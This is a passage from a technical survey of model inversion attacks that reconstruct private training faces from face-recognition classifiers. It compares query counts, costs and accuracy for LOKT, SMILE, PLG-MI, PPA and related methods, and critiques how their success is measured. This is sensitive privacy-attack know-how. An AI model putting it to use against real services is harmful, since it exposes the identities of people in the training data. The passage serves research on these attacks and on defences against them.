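KED-MI scored 42% against C but at most 10% against the copies trained on public photographs. Nguyen and colleagues then used G to produce 500,000 more faces, labelled them with T and trained further copies on them. For the final attack, they ran PLG-MI's search on the copies, using LOKT's generator instead of PLG-MI's.

| Attack accuracy on CelebA | Access to T | face.evoLVe | ResNet-152 | VGG16 |
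|---|---|---|---|---|
| BREP-MI | Hard labels | 74% | 71% | 57% |
| LOKT, attacking C | Hard labels | 81% | 72% | 71% |
| LOKT, one further copy | Hard labels | 93% | 90% | 86% |
| LOKT, three further copies | Hard labels | 94% | 92% | 87% |
| KED-MI | White-box | 81% | 80% | 74% |
| PLG-MI | White-box | 99% | 100% | 97% |

With three copies, LOKT scores 20 to 30 points higher than BREP-MI and comes within 5 to 10 points of PLG-MI, which has white-box access. It also scores higher than KED-MI, another white-box attack, so on this test a better attack more than makes up for not having the target model's parameters.

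A copy trained on hard labels can guide a search for high values of T_k, even though those labels contain no probabilities. Nguyen and colleagues explain this by the order in which networks learn. A network first learns the patterns that most images with the same label share, so it soon gives high probabilities to typical faces of person k but takes longer to do so for unusual ones. T also tends to be more confident about the typical faces. Most of the generated faces to which the copy gave a probability above 0.9 also had a high T_k.

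A copy made for another purpose may not work as well. The attack scored 67% instead of 93% when it used the same kind of copy made with a leading model-stealing method, which also uses only hard labels.

*Unstoppable Attack* (2023) trains a conditional diffusion model on public images, with T's hard labels as the conditions. The attacker then enters random noise and a person's label, and the model generates a face without a search. This takes only one query per public image, but it depends on T having assigned some public images to that person.

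### When most private people get no public faces

That condition often fails when T recognises thousands of people. In *From Head to Tail*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) sent 20,000 faces from a generator trained on CelebA to a ResNet-50 that recognises 8,631 people from the VGGFace2 collection. The model never ranked about 66% of those people first, and it ranked only 9% first for five or more faces. A distribution like this, in which a few classes have most of the examples and many classes have hardly any, is called long-tailed.

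More queries help only slowly, because the target model assigns most of the new faces to people who already have many. Even with a generator trained on FFHQ, a more varied collection of faces, 54% of the people still had no faces assigned to them.

Their attack, SMILE, uses soft labels, which contain some information even about people who are never ranked first. The attacker queries T on 2,500 generated faces and trains a substitute on the answers. The substitute starts as a face recogniser trained on other people, and the attacker adjusts only its last layers, since 2,500 examples are too few to retrain the whole network. During training, each face has the weight

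w = (1 − β) / (1 − β^(n+1))

where n is the number of faces for which the same top-ranked person appears among T's ten most likely people. With β = 0.9, a face counts 0.53 if its top-ranked person appears in no other face's top ten, and close to 0.10 if that person appears in very many. The rare people therefore have up to five times as much influence per face.

The substitute is still a poor copy. In one test it correctly identified only 9% of private photographs, up from 3% with ordinary distillation. SMILE therefore uses it only to find a starting point. The attacker runs a white-box search on the substitute, then improves the resulting latent vector using a gradient-free optimiser and about 1,000 queries to T.

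Li and colleagues compared SMILE with two earlier attacks that use soft labels. Mirror uses a genetic algorithm, which keeps a pool of latent vectors and repeatedly combines the highest-scoring ones. RLB-MI uses reinforcement learning to learn, by trial and error, how to change z to raise T's score. The table gives results for the ResNet-50, with the white-box Plug & Play attack for reference.

| Attack | Access to T | Queries for 1 person | Queries for 50 people | Accuracy, CelebA generator | Accuracy, FFHQ generator |
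|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror | Soft labels | 120,000 | 1.1 million | 24% | 45% |
| RLB-MI | Soft labels | 80,000 | 4 million | 43% | 63% |
| SMILE | Soft labels | 3,500 | 52,500 | 44% | 69% |
| Plug & Play | White-box | 24,000 (run locally) | 995,000 (run locally) | 100% | 98% |

On this model, SMILE is about as accurate as RLB-MI or slightly better, and it uses a small fraction of the queries. The test covers only 49 people, so a difference of one or two points is not meaningful. RLB-MI's scores may also be too high. The evaluation classifier gave very high confidence scores to some badly distorted RLB-MI images, which suggests they were adversarial examples that both networks misclassified. When the attacks used the CelebA generator against a network trained on images of 10,575 people from another dataset, RLB-MI scored 0% and SMILE scored 39% to 52%.

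The gap to the white-box attack is much larger here than in LOKT's results on CelebA. This is partly due to the low number of queries, since SMILE improved when Li and colleagues allowed it more. *PPO-MI* (2025) also tries to reduce the number of queries, using a different reinforcement-learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation.

### What the queries cost

Commercial face-recognition services charge $0.001 or more per query, according to Li and colleagues. At that price, attacking one person costs about $3.50 with SMILE and $80 with RLB-MI. A service may also notice tens of thousands of requests with very similar faces and block the account.

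The hard-label attacks need far more queries than SMILE, though BREP-MI needs somewhat fewer per person than RLB-MI. In Nguyen and colleagues' comparison on CelebA, BREP-MI used about 18 million queries to attack 300 people, or 60,000 per person, and LOKT used 12.7 million. At $0.001 per query, the attacks would cost about $18,000 and $12,700.

Kahla and colleagues reported a much lower figure for BREP-MI, 10,000 to 16,000 queries per person. Their figure probably leaves out the last, unsuccessful stage of the search, since it matches the number of queries needed to reach a good radius. That last stage alone takes more than 32,000 queries, because the search in their experiments used 32 points per round and stopped only after 1,000 rounds without success.

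LOKT needs fewer queries than BREP-MI only when the attacker targets more than about 210 people. Its 12.7 million queries go into training the generator and the copies, which cover all 1,000 people, so attacking the other 700 would take no further queries. BREP-MI starts again for each person and needs 60,000 queries each time. It also uses less of each answer, because it records only whether the person T ranks first is person k, while LOKT uses the identity of that person.

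### How much protection a shorter answer gives

A service can return less information by rounding its scores, listing only the top few, or giving only a hard label. Rounded scores and top-few lists still identify the top-ranked person, apart from occasional ties after rounding. An attacker can therefore ignore the scores and use a hard-label attack, so LOKT's accuracy is a lower bound on what an attacker with enough queries can achieve in all three cases.

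On CelebA that minimum is high, at 87% to 94%, compared with 97% to 100% for PLG-MI with the model's parameters. It is lower on FaceScrub, where LOKT scored 59% and PLG-MI with the parameters scored 93%, using public and private faces from the same collection. The gap of 5 to 34 points in these tests combines the loss from hiding the parameters with the loss from returning only hard labels. The two losses can't be separated because no soft-label attack was run under the same conditions.

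Listing only the top few scores probably hides details such as pose better than it hides identity. Yang and colleagues still got recognisable faces from 10 of 530 probabilities, although the pose was lost. Rounding should have a similar effect, because with 1,000 people most of a stranger's probabilities are below 0.005 and become zero when rounded to two decimal places. Rounding would also hinder a search that moves in small steps. If a change to z raises T_k from 0.412 to 0.414, the rounded score stays at 0.41, and the attacker has to try a larger change. None of the main experiments here tested rounded scores, so the size of either effect is unknown.

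Hard labels give more protection when T recognises thousands of people. LOKT and BREP-MI were tested on models that recognise at most 1,000. When the 8,631-person model labelled 2,500 generated faces, it assigned none to 88% of the people, and BREP-MI has no starting point for a person without one. Li and colleagues tried a hard-label version of SMILE only on the people who were assigned the most faces. It scored 22%, while the soft-label version scored 44% on people chosen without regard to how many faces they were assigned. The hard-label version also skipped the final search, so the labels may not account for the whole difference.

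Some people seem to be exposed no matter which public faces the attacker uses. Li and colleagues listed the 300 people who received the most faces from the CelebA generator and the 300 who received the most from the FFHQ generator. With 2,500 faces from each generator, 47 people were on both lists, compared with about 10 expected by chance.

Hard labels also make it much harder to reconstruct a particular photograph. *On the Relationship between Model Quantization and Model Inversion Attacks* points out that this requires the photograph's own prediction vector or internal features, which a label-only service doesn't release. But an attacker who can query T repeatedly may be able to estimate the missing scores. *Label-only Model Inversion Attack* (Ye, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) uses T's error rate to estimate how far images typically lie from the decision boundary, converts that distance into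 confidence scores, and trains an inverse network on those scores. With enough queries, even hard labels reveal how T's answers change when the input changes slightly, so *Robust Privacy* (2026) proposes a defence that hides these changes.

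## How success depends on the overlap between public and private data

All these attacks learn what faces look like from public images, and their results depend heavily on which images the attacker has. KED-MI's attack accuracy against the same VGG16, trained on CelebA, falls from 72% to 13% when the public faces come from FaceScrub instead of CelebA.

### Four kinds of overlap

Researchers often explain such results by how much the public and private data "overlap", but the word can mean several things. The two sets may contain the same people or, more generally, the same classes. They may have similar distributions of age, expression, lighting and camera quality. The faces may have the same crop and pose, so that the eyes fall on roughly the same pixels in both sets. The word can also refer to the number of public images, which isn't strictly a kind of overlap but limits how much of the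 private distribution those images can cover.

Most benchmarks deliberately keep people in the private data out of the public data. In the usual CelebA test, the target model trains on images of 1,000 people, and the public images show only the other 9,000 or so. But both sets still match closely in other ways, because they both show celebrities and CelebA's compilers gathered and aligned all the photographs by the same procedure. A real attacker will seldom have public data this similar to the private data, so these tests favour the attacker. Most of the main results for GMI, KED-MI and PLG-MI come from such tests.

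Crop and pose are probably the easiest features of the private images for a real attacker to match. Anyone who uses a face recogniser needs to know how to crop the pictures they send to it. The people's ages and the lighting in the private images are harder to match, because the attacker doesn't know them.

### Whether the public images include the targets

Shared people are harder to exclude when the public and private data come from different collections. CelebA, FaceScrub and PubFig83 (a small collection of public figures) all show well-known people, so the same actor could easily be in two of them. Chen and colleagues state that their public and private data have no classes in common, but they don't describe a check for people who appear in both CelebA and FaceScrub. Peng, Han and colleagues state in *Pseudo-Private Data Guided Model Inversion Attacks* (2024) that they ensured no identities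 overlapped. One of their public collections is FFHQ, a set of 70,000 faces from the photo-sharing site Flickr. FFHQ doesn't include names, so confirming that no one appears in both the public and private data would require comparing the faces themselves. The same uncertainty applies to any ready-made generator trained on FFHQ.

A successful attack would mean something different if the public and private data included some of the same people. If a public photograph shows person 412, the target model T will probably give it a high probability for person 412. PLG-MI would then give the photograph the pseudo-label 412 and train the generator on that person's real face. T would still have leaked which public face belongs to person 412, but much of the likeness would come from the public photograph.

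Two observations suggest that having the same people in the public and private data has little effect on the published averages. Chen and colleagues compared their reconstructions with the closest faces in the public part of CelebA and found that the attack had not simply copied those faces. FaceScrub gives the attacker worse results than FFHQ, even though it is more likely to share people with CelebA. Neither observation rules out an effect for particular people.

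### Fewer public images, or images from another collection

Zhang and colleagues tested the amount and source of public data separately in their work on GMI. They first reduced the number of people in the public part of CelebA from 1,000 to 100, which made the public set a tenth the size of the private one. They then replaced the CelebA public set with PubFig83, which has 13,600 photographs of 83 people.

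| Attack accuracy on CelebA models | VGG16 | LeNet | face.evoLVe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public CelebA, 1,000 people | 78% | 81% | 77% |
| Public CelebA, 250 people | 77% | 75% | 77% |
| Public CelebA, 160 people | 75% | 77% | 77% |
| Public CelebA, 100 people | 72% | 75% | 70% |
| PubFig83 | 48% | 52% | 56% |
| PubFig83, aligned and cropped | 67% | 66% | 70% |

These figures are far above GMI's main results of 28% to 46%. Zhang and colleagues don't specify the setting, but the figures almost certainly come from the easier test in which the attacker already has a photograph of the target with the centre of the face blacked out. For comparison, Zhang and colleagues list scores of 14%, 9% and 12% for the pixel search on the three models, which exactly match its scores in that test. The pixel search scored 0% when the attacker had no photograph. The match also suggests that the model labelled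 LeNet, a small early network, may really be the ResNet-152, for which the pixel search scored 9%.

Cutting the public data to a tenth lowered the attacker's success by only 6 or 7 points, while switching to PubFig83 lowered it by 21 to 30 points. A shortage of photographs can't be the reason for the larger drop, since PubFig83 has several times as many as the smallest CelebA set.

Much of the accuracy loss came from differences in crop and pose. Zhang and colleagues used a standard tool to find the eyes and other landmarks in the PubFig83 photographs, rotated each face until the eyes were level, and cropped away the background. This recovered about half to two thirds of the loss. Results with the aligned PubFig83 faces were 0 to 9 points below those with 100 CelebA people, the fairest comparison because the two sets have similar numbers of people. Sunglasses may explain some of the remaining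 gap, since they are more common in PubFig83 and alignment can't remove them.

The masked photograph probably makes the attack less sensitive to its public data. The photograph already shows the target's hair, pose and lighting, so the generator has to supply only the middle of the face. An attacker who starts with no photograph may need more public images than these results suggest, and may see a larger drop in success when using a different collection.

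Other kinds of attack may also need more public data. Yang and colleagues' inverse network reconstructed unseen photographs much better after they added public CelebA faces to its training set. The added faces increased both the size and the variety of the training set, so the improvement could have come from either or both.

### CelebA, FFHQ and FaceScrub compared

In later tests, the attacker has no photograph of the target. Both Chen and colleagues and *Pseudo Label-Guided Model Inversion Attack via Conditional Generative Adversarial Network* report attacks on a VGG16 trained on CelebA, using public data from three collections.

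| Attack accuracy on VGG16 | Public CelebA | Public FFHQ | Public FaceScrub |
|---|---|---|---|
| GMI, run by Chen and colleagues | 21% | 15% | 3% |
| GMI, run by Yuan and colleagues | 21% | 11% | 2% |
| KED-MI, as published by Chen and colleagues | 72% | 36% | 13% |
| KED-MI, rerun by Yuan and colleagues | 63% | 34% | 5% |
| PLG-MI, as published | 97% | 89% | 55% |

Every attack works best when the public images come from CelebA and worst when they come from FaceScrub. Switching from CelebA to FFHQ reduces KED-MI's accuracy by about half and PLG-MI's by less than a tenth. Switching to FaceScrub reduces KED-MI's accuracy by more than four fifths and PLG-MI's by a little over two fifths. Much of the difference between the two attacks is therefore not visible when both the public and private images come from CelebA. An attacker with FaceScrub would reconstruct roughly one person in two with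 PLG-MI, but at best about one in eight with KED-MI.

PLG-MI may be less sensitive partly because it uses only some of the public images. Top-n selection keeps the faces that T scores highest for each private person, and these should be somewhat closer to the private data than the full public collection is. The direct penalty from T in the generator's training also seems to help. When Yuan and colleagues varied the penalty's weight with FaceScrub as public data, the attack did best at an intermediate value.

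The published FaceScrub result for PLG-MI may be higher than the attack generally achieves. Peng and colleagues measured 34% on a VGG16, even though they included only 50 people for whom PLG-MI had produced good images. On face.evoLVe, Yuan and colleagues reported 57%. *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*, a later paper largely by the same researchers as the 2024 study, reports 32%. The reruns used much shorter searches, which may explain part of the difference. With FFHQ, the results on face.evoLVe are closer, at 95% and 89%.

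Chen and colleagues suggest that FaceScrub is a poor source because its images have lower resolution, and some are badly lit or show only part of a face. Yuan and colleagues suggest that its photographs differ more from CelebA's because they come from the internet, but so do CelebA's. FaceScrub has only 530 people, though Zhang and colleagues' results with 100 people suggest that this isn't the main problem. No one has tested these explanations directly, for example by aligning FaceScrub's faces in the same way as PubFig83's.

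Even with a better search, the attack loses accuracy when its public images come from a different collection than the private ones. Peng and colleagues ran KED-MI on the VGG16 with both its original loss and Nguyen and colleagues' logit-based loss. When FFHQ replaced CelebA as the source of public images, accuracy fell from 73% to 41% with the original loss and from 86% to 58% with the new one. The new loss raised both scores but narrowed the gap between them by only a few points.

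A public collection's variety can also make it useful, even if the collection isn't especially close to the private data. To attack a model trained on VGGFace2, Li and colleagues used generators trained on two other collections, FFHQ and CelebA. All three of the query-only attacks they tested did 20 to 26 points better with the FFHQ generator.

### Measuring the difference between two collections

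Peng and colleagues tried to put a number on the distribution shift. They used the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares two sets of images through a similarity function s:

MMD² = average s within set 1 + average s within set 2 − 2 · average s between the sets

Suppose the average similarity between two faces is 0.8 within each set and 0.5 across the sets. Then MMD² is 0.8 + 0.8 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.6. If the sets have the same distribution, all three averages are about equal and MMD² is close to zero.

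A maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) test found statistically significant differences between the private CelebA faces and the public collections. The test used between 1,000 and 10,000 faces from each set and detected the differences more reliably as the number grew. This result is weak evidence of a large difference, because with enough images such a test can detect even a very small one.

To see how the size of the shift affects an attack, Peng and colleagues mixed private CelebA photographs into FFHQ or FaceScrub:

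p_mixed = α · p_pub + (1 − α) · p_priv

One experiment mixed public and private data, varying the private share from 20% to 80% in steps of 20 points. Attack accuracy fell steadily as the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the mixture and the private data increased. The trend was the same for VGG16, face.evoLVe and ResNet-152.

Adding private photographs makes the mixture more like the private data, but it also gives the generator the faces of the people under attack. Some of the improvement could therefore come from those shared identities rather than from the smaller distribution shift. A cleaner test would mix in CelebA photographs of people who are not in the private set.

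### Why the generator limits the search

*Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* explains geometrically what the search can and can't use. An attack on a deep network changes the latent vector z, so the image can change only in ways the generator G can produce.

Let g be the gradient of the identity loss with respect to the pixels. Let J be the generator's Jacobian, a table with one column for each number in z. Each column lists how all the pixels change when that number increases slightly. By the chain rule, the gradient for z is Jᵀg, so a small descent step of size η changes the image by approximately

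−η · J Jᵀ g

The result is always a combination of the columns of J. Any part of g that is perpendicular to all those columns becomes zero when multiplied by Jᵀ, so it has no effect on the search.

In a small example, an image has three pixels and the generator has two latent numbers, z. The first number changes only the first pixel, and the second changes only the second. If the loss gradient for the image is g = (0.3, 0.4, 1.2), the gradient for z is (0.3, 0.4), and the image moves in the direction (−0.3, −0.4, 0). Changing the third pixel would reduce the loss fastest, but changing z has no effect on that pixel.

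Losing part of the gradient usually helps. T's pixel-level gradient looks like noise, and following all of it produces the meaningless patterns of the 2015 pixel search. The generator filters out most of that noise because no face in its training data varies that way.

The same filter can also discard useful information. Suppose many people in the private photographs have heavy beards, but almost none in the public ones do. T's gradient may indicate that adding a beard would make the image look more like person 412. If no small change to z adds a beard, the search loses that part of the gradient along with the noise. This would explain why attacks get worse when the public data lack features common in the private data, although the paper's experiments don't measure how the lost part varies between public collections.

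### How much of the gradient the search uses

The paper measures the usable part of the gradient with an alignment score:

alignment = ‖P g‖ / ‖g‖

P projects the gradient g onto the directions in which the generator can change the image. The score is 1 if the whole gradient lies in those directions and 0 if none of it does. In the three-pixel example, the projected gradient has length 0.5 and the whole gradient has length 1.3, so the score is 0.5/1.3, or about 0.38.

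Even a random direction has a score above zero. For a generator with k latent numbers and an image with d pixel values, the expected score is about √(k/d). With 100 latent numbers and 12,288 pixel values, this is 0.09. For StyleGAN, which has 512 latent numbers and produces larger images with about 150,000 pixel values, it is 0.058.

For ordinary face recognisers, the measured scores were only slightly above these random levels and stayed low throughout the search, while T's confidence in the target rose steadily. PLG-MI scored higher than GMI and KED-MI when both used the logit-based loss. The paper suggests that PLG-MI's conditional generator may account for this, and that better alignment may partly explain the attack's success.

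To test whether alignment matters, the researchers retrained a face.evoLVe model on images of 100 people from CelebA, adding a loss term that rewarded gradients that pointed along directions in which natural images vary. They estimated those directions with Stable Diffusion's image decoder. They saved several versions of the model during training, then attacked each with GMI, using the logit-based loss and a StyleGAN generator.

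| Version of the target model | Alignment score in training | Test accuracy | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.175 | 96.5% | 77.9% |
| A | 0.253 | 94.9% | 79.7% |
| B | 0.339 | 93.8% | 80.8% |
| C | 0.406 | 91.8% | 69.7% |

Attack accuracy first rose slightly with alignment and then fell sharply. Versions A and B support the paper's hypothesis because they were easier to attack even though they recognised people less accurately, and a less accurate model usually leaks less. In version C, the loss of accuracy seems to have outweighed the better alignment. The support is modest because the gain was only three points and the researchers ran only one attack on each version.

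They also improved alignment without changing the target model. At each step of the search, the attacker makes several copies of the current image with small random crops, flips and rotations, then averages T's gradients over the copies. Averaging tends to cancel the noise, which differs from copy to copy, and preserve the parts of the gradient that describe the face.

When GMI used the logit-based loss, distilled copies of T and a StyleGAN generator, this averaging raised its accuracy on the VGG16 from 94% to 96% with public CelebA faces and from 73% to 81% with FFHQ. On face.evoLVe, accuracy rose from 94% to 97% with CelebA and from 74% to 85% with FFHQ. The gains were larger with FFHQ, but the attack also had more failures to correct there, and the averaging corrected a somewhat smaller share of them, 30% on the VGG16 and 42% on face.evoLVe, compared with 38% and 49% with CelebA. For KED-MI,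 the same averaging made almost no difference with either collection. Better gradients help some attacks, but they don't seem to remove the problem caused by a shift.

### Starting from a general face generator

An attacker who can't find closely matching public data can use a more versatile generator. Struppek and colleagues did this in their 2022 Plug & Play attack (PPA), using StyleGAN2 models that others had trained on broad collections such as FFHQ. The same generator can be used to attack many target models because its training doesn't involve any of them.

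PPA has three stages. First, the attacker draws many random latent vectors, runs the resulting faces through T, and keeps those with the highest probabilities for person k. Second, the attacker improves each of them with gradients from T, using the Poincaré loss. Third, the attacker applies N random transformations A_1, …, A_N to each finished image x and calculates

S_k(x) = (1/N) Σ_i T_k(A_i(x))

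The attacker then keeps the images with the highest S_k. Suppose two reconstructions both have a T_k of 0.99. After four random crops, one scores 0.90, 0.80, 0.95 and 0.85, and the other scores 0.90, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.15. Their averages are 0.88 and 0.30, so the attacker keeps the first. The second probably depended on a pattern of pixels that cropping destroyed.

The first stage is particularly useful with a general generator. Most faces from such a generator look nothing like person k, and a search can leave many features of a badly chosen starting face unchanged. Choosing among hundreds of faces lets the attacker start in roughly the right part of the latent space.

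PPA does well even when its generator was trained on a different collection from the classifier. With an FFHQ generator, Peng and colleagues measured 65% to 81% on three CelebA classifiers and 74% to 83% on three FaceScrub classifiers. They left out the final selection step, so the complete attack would probably score higher. By contrast, KED-MI and GMI mostly failed when Struppek and colleagues tried them on a FaceScrub classifier with public faces from another collection.

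The comparison doesn't show how much of PPA's advantage comes from the generator, because PPA also has a better loss and selects its images. The attacks on 64-by-64-pixel images suggest that a powerful generator is not enough by itself, since the version of GMI with StyleGAN and distilled copies still lost about 20 points when FFHQ replaced CelebA. But a shift doesn't always reduce success by much. In Li and colleagues' test on VGGFace2, PPA succeeded almost every time with either generator.

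### Retuning the generator on its own reconstructions

PPA never changes its generator, so if faces like person k's are rare in FFHQ, they remain rare among the generator's outputs no matter how many people the attacker reconstructs. Pseudo-private data guided model inversion (PPDG-MI), which Peng and colleagues presented at NeurIPS in 2024, addresses this by using the results of one attack to prepare the generator for the next.

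The attacker first runs an ordinary attack on person k and keeps the reconstructions with the highest average scores under random transformations, as in PPA's final stage. These images stand in for the private photographs. The attacker then adjusts the generator to produce similar faces more often, and repeats the attack with the new generator.

Peng and colleagues illustrate the idea with points in a plane. They trained a classifier on three clusters of points and a GAN on a separate public cluster, then tried to recover points from one private cluster. With a fixed generator, 23% of the reconstructions fell within three standard deviations of that cluster's centre. When they retuned the generator once and kept the total number of search steps the same, all of the reconstructions fell within that range.

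To retune a small generator that they trained from scratch, the attacker continues its GAN training on the public images plus the selected reconstructions. A large StyleGAN requires more careful retuning. When Peng and colleagues adjusted one to match the whole set of reconstructions directly, attack accuracy dropped from 84% to 18% because the change damaged the generator's ability to produce faces.

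Their solution makes smaller, local changes. For each selected reconstruction x̂, the attacker looks for a similar face that the generator already produces readily:

z_p = the z that minimises d(x̂, G(z)) − λ · D(G(z))

Here d is a perceptual distance, which compares features from an image network instead of raw pixels. D is the discriminator, whose score serves as a rough guide to how common a face is among the generator's outputs. The attacker then fixes z_p and adjusts G's parameters to reduce

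d(x̂, G(z_p))

The one-image version moves a common output of the generator slightly closer to the reconstruction. Other versions move a whole batch of faces at once, using maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) or a similar measure to compare the batch with a set of reconstructions. The batch versions worked better, probably because a single bad reconstruction has less influence.

With an FFHQ generator, the MMD version raised PPA's accuracy by 7 to 8 points on the three CelebA classifiers and by 4 to 8 points on the three FaceScrub classifiers. Peng and colleagues split the original number of search steps between the two rounds, so the gain doesn't come from a longer search. More rounds of retuning improved the results further.

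Each pair of figures gives attack accuracy for 64-by-64-pixel images on a VGG16 trained on CelebA, before and after one round of retuning. Comparing the two shows whether retuning makes up for a shift between the public and private data.

| Attack | Public CelebA | Public FFHQ |
|---|---|---|
| GMI | 18% → 23% | 9% → 10% |
| GMI with the logit-based loss | 65% → 77% | 38% → 51% |
| KED-MI | 73% → 76% | 41% → 41% |
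| KED-MI with the logit-based loss | 86% → 87% | 58% → 62% |

Retuning nearly always helps, but it doesn't close the gap between FFHQ and CelebA. Even the most successful case, GMI with the logit-based loss, scores 51% with FFHQ after retuning, still well below its 65% with CelebA before retuning. The gains aren't consistently larger with FFHQ either.

A likely reason is that the selected reconstructions are outputs of the generator. Retuning makes the generator produce those faces more often, which helps if it can already produce the private faces but produces them only rarely. It helps much less if the generator can't produce them at all. Wang and colleagues drew the same distinction in their common generator assumption.

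Retuning can also make an attack worse. It lowered the accuracy of KED-MI with the logit-based loss from 72% to 61% on face.evoLVe with FFHQ. If the first round produces faces that get high scores from T but don't resemble person k, retuning produces more faces like them. The attacker can't easily detect this, because the selection also relies on T's scores.

The first reconstructions are most likely to be poor when the public data differ greatly from the private data, which is also when the attacker most needs a better generator. With FaceScrub as public data, many of PLG-MI's images were too poor for retuning to work. Peng and colleagues therefore chose 50 of 100 people by hand for that test, and retuning added only one or two points even for them.

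## What the reconstructions reveal and how success is measured

An attacker can judge a reconstruction only by the target model's scores, but researchers can also compare it with the private photographs to check whether a high score corresponds to a real likeness.

### A typical face instead of a copied photograph

These attacks produce a picture typical of a class, not a copy of a particular training photograph, because the identity loss doesn't refer to individual photographs. When Chen and colleagues drew several KED-MI faces for the same person, the faces differed in pose, expression, hair and beard. The attacker can't tell which of these details, if any, come from the private photographs.

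A copy would usually be a more serious leak than a likeness, because a photograph can also show where someone was and who was with them. To prove copying, a researcher would have to show that a reconstruction is much closer to one training photograph than to other photographs of the same person that T never trained on. The usual feature distance doesn't test this, because it is also small for a good likeness. The 2014 warfarin study made this kind of comparison between patients in the training set and others, and found a small difference.

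How much a typical image reveals depends on what the class contains. In face recognition, each class is one person, so a typical image shows that person's face. In Chen and colleagues' X-ray test, the private classes are conditions such as pneumonia. A successful reconstruction shows what a chest X-ray with that label tends to look like, rather than any one patient's chest. KED-MI's 47% attack accuracy on X-rays is therefore a poor measure of the risk to patients. A medical classifier would raise the same concern as a face recogniser if each of its classes were one patient.

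### Whether the attack returns a public lookalike

The generator learns from public faces, so an attack might return the public face that most resembles person 412. To check for such copying, Chen and colleagues took several private photographs, found the public face closest to each in the evaluation classifier's features, and set those faces beside the reconstructions. They found no copying by GMI or KED-MI.

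This check is a visual comparison of selected examples, and it covers only the neighbours of the private photographs. A reconstruction could still be a near copy of some other public face. A stricter check would search the public data for the nearest neighbour of each reconstruction.

*MIRROR* (An, Tao and colleagues, 2022) tested the lookalike explanation with human judges. Its attack searches a StyleGAN trained on public faces. Participants saw a reconstruction and five real photographs, one of the target, and chose the person who matched. The researchers varied the other four photographs.

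| The other four photographs | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Random people from the private data | 95.7% |
| The people in the private data most similar to the target | 89.3% |
| CelebA faces that the target model mistook for the target | 78.8% |

Guessing would be right 20% of the time. The last row is the most useful because the four other faces are the public lookalikes. If the attack had only returned another lookalike, participants should have had little reason to prefer the real target. The samples were small, with nine people and 20 questions in each of the first two tests, but the results are far above chance. They fit Zhang and colleagues' finding that a public generator without guidance from the target model never produced the intended person.

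### Sex, age and facial hair

A reconstruction can reveal something about a person even if nobody would recognise the face. Chen and colleagues used a classifier trained on CelebA's attribute labels to measure how often the reconstructions had the right attributes.

| Attribute | GMI | KED-MI |
|---|---|---|
| Male | 86% | 94% |
| Young | 72% | 82% |
| No beard | 84% | 90% |
| Moustache | 90% | 93% |
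| Glasses | 95% | 96% |
| Heavy makeup | 61% | 72% |
| Lipstick | 57% | 74% |

Chen and colleagues don't report how common each attribute is, which makes some of these figures hard to interpret. If 95% of people wear no glasses, always answering "no glasses" is right 95% of the time, so the scores for glasses and moustaches may mean very little. The result for sex is more informative because CelebA contains many men and many women, so an attacker couldn't reach 94% by always giving the same answer. The scores for makeup and lipstick probably improve partly because KED-MI gets the person's sex right more often.

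### False positives in attack accuracy

Attack accuracy relies on an evaluation classifier that researchers train for the same task as T, on the same private photographs. Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation* that this similarity inflates the results. Some reconstructions are Type I adversarial examples, images that a classifier assigns to a person they don't resemble. Adversarial examples often transfer between networks, especially those trained on similar data for the same task, so an image that exploits a weakness of T may also get the intended label from the evaluation classifier.

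To measure the problem, Ho and colleagues used Gemini 2.0, a language model that accepts both images and text, as the judge. For each reconstruction, they showed it alongside four real photographs of the target and asked whether they depicted the same individual. On real FaceScrub photographs, Gemini answered "yes" for 94% of matching pairs and 4% of non-matching ones. The researchers then rescored 27 combinations of attack, target model and data. The table gives seven of them. "KED-MI family, improved" means the attack with Nguyen and colleagues' logit-based loss and distilled copies.

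| Attack | Private data | Public data | Target model | Evaluation classifier | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KED-MI | CelebA | CelebA | VGG16 | 73% | 70% |
| KED-MI family, improved | CelebA | CelebA | VGG16 | 90% | 80% |
| PLG-MI | CelebA | CelebA | VGG16 | 99% | 74% |
| KED-MI | CelebA | FFHQ | VGG16 | 42% | 38% |
| KED-MI family, improved | CelebA | FFHQ | VGG16 | 63% | 55% |
| PLG-MI | CelebA | FFHQ | VGG16 | 89% | 48% |
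| Plug & Play | FaceScrub | FFHQ | ResNet-18 | 91% | 28% |

With Gemini as the judge, PLG-MI is no longer the best attack on the VGG16. Its lead over KED-MI shrinks from 26 points to 4 with public CelebA faces, and from 46 to 10 with FFHQ. Much of its apparent advantage, including its tolerance of a shift between public and private data, may therefore come from images that classifiers assign to the target person but that don't resemble them. The attacks still reveal a good deal, since Gemini accepted at least 70% of the images in the first three rows.

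Ho and colleagues report false positive rates of up to 99%, meaning that the evaluation classifier accepted 99% of the PLG-MI images that Gemini had rejected. Gemini rejected only 26 of every 100 images in that test, so about a quarter of the classifier's successes were false. For the Plug & Play attack in the last row, about 70% of the successes were false.

The classifier also accepted 98% of the PLG-MI images that Gemini had accepted, so its decisions were almost unrelated to Gemini's. The same was true for a much weaker attack, KED-MI against a ResNet-152 with FFHQ as public data, where the classifier accepted 54% of the images that Gemini accepted and 51% of those that Gemini rejected.

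To argue that adversarial patterns are responsible, Ho and colleagues paired random FFHQ photographs with random FaceScrub identities. An evaluation classifier assigned fewer than 1% of these photographs to the paired identity, but it assigned 89% of the rejected Plug & Play images to the intended person. This control is weaker than it looks because a random stranger has no reason to resemble the target, whereas a failed reconstruction may have the target's jaw and eyebrows without being a convincing match. Public faces that T scores highly for the target would make a better comparison.

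Gemini makes mistakes too. Four people independently rated 300 reconstructions, and Ho and colleagues kept the 215 on which at least three agreed. Gemini accepted 95% of the images that people had accepted, but also 23% of those they had rejected. These percentages imply that people accepted 62 of the 215 (29%), while Gemini accepted about 44%. Gemini's scores may therefore still be too high, although including the discarded images, which were the doubtful ones, might have changed the balance. In another comparison with human judgments, the false positive rate was 15% for Gemini and 44% for the evaluation classifier.

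Rewording the question put to Gemini shifted one attack's score by about three points. Changing the photographs of the target made less difference, and Gemini 2.5 gave nearly the same score as Gemini 2.0. ChatGPT-5 refused about four fifths of the queries until the researchers removed the wording about identity. Judging 71,880 images with Gemini cost about $21.

### Using captions and labels as a measure

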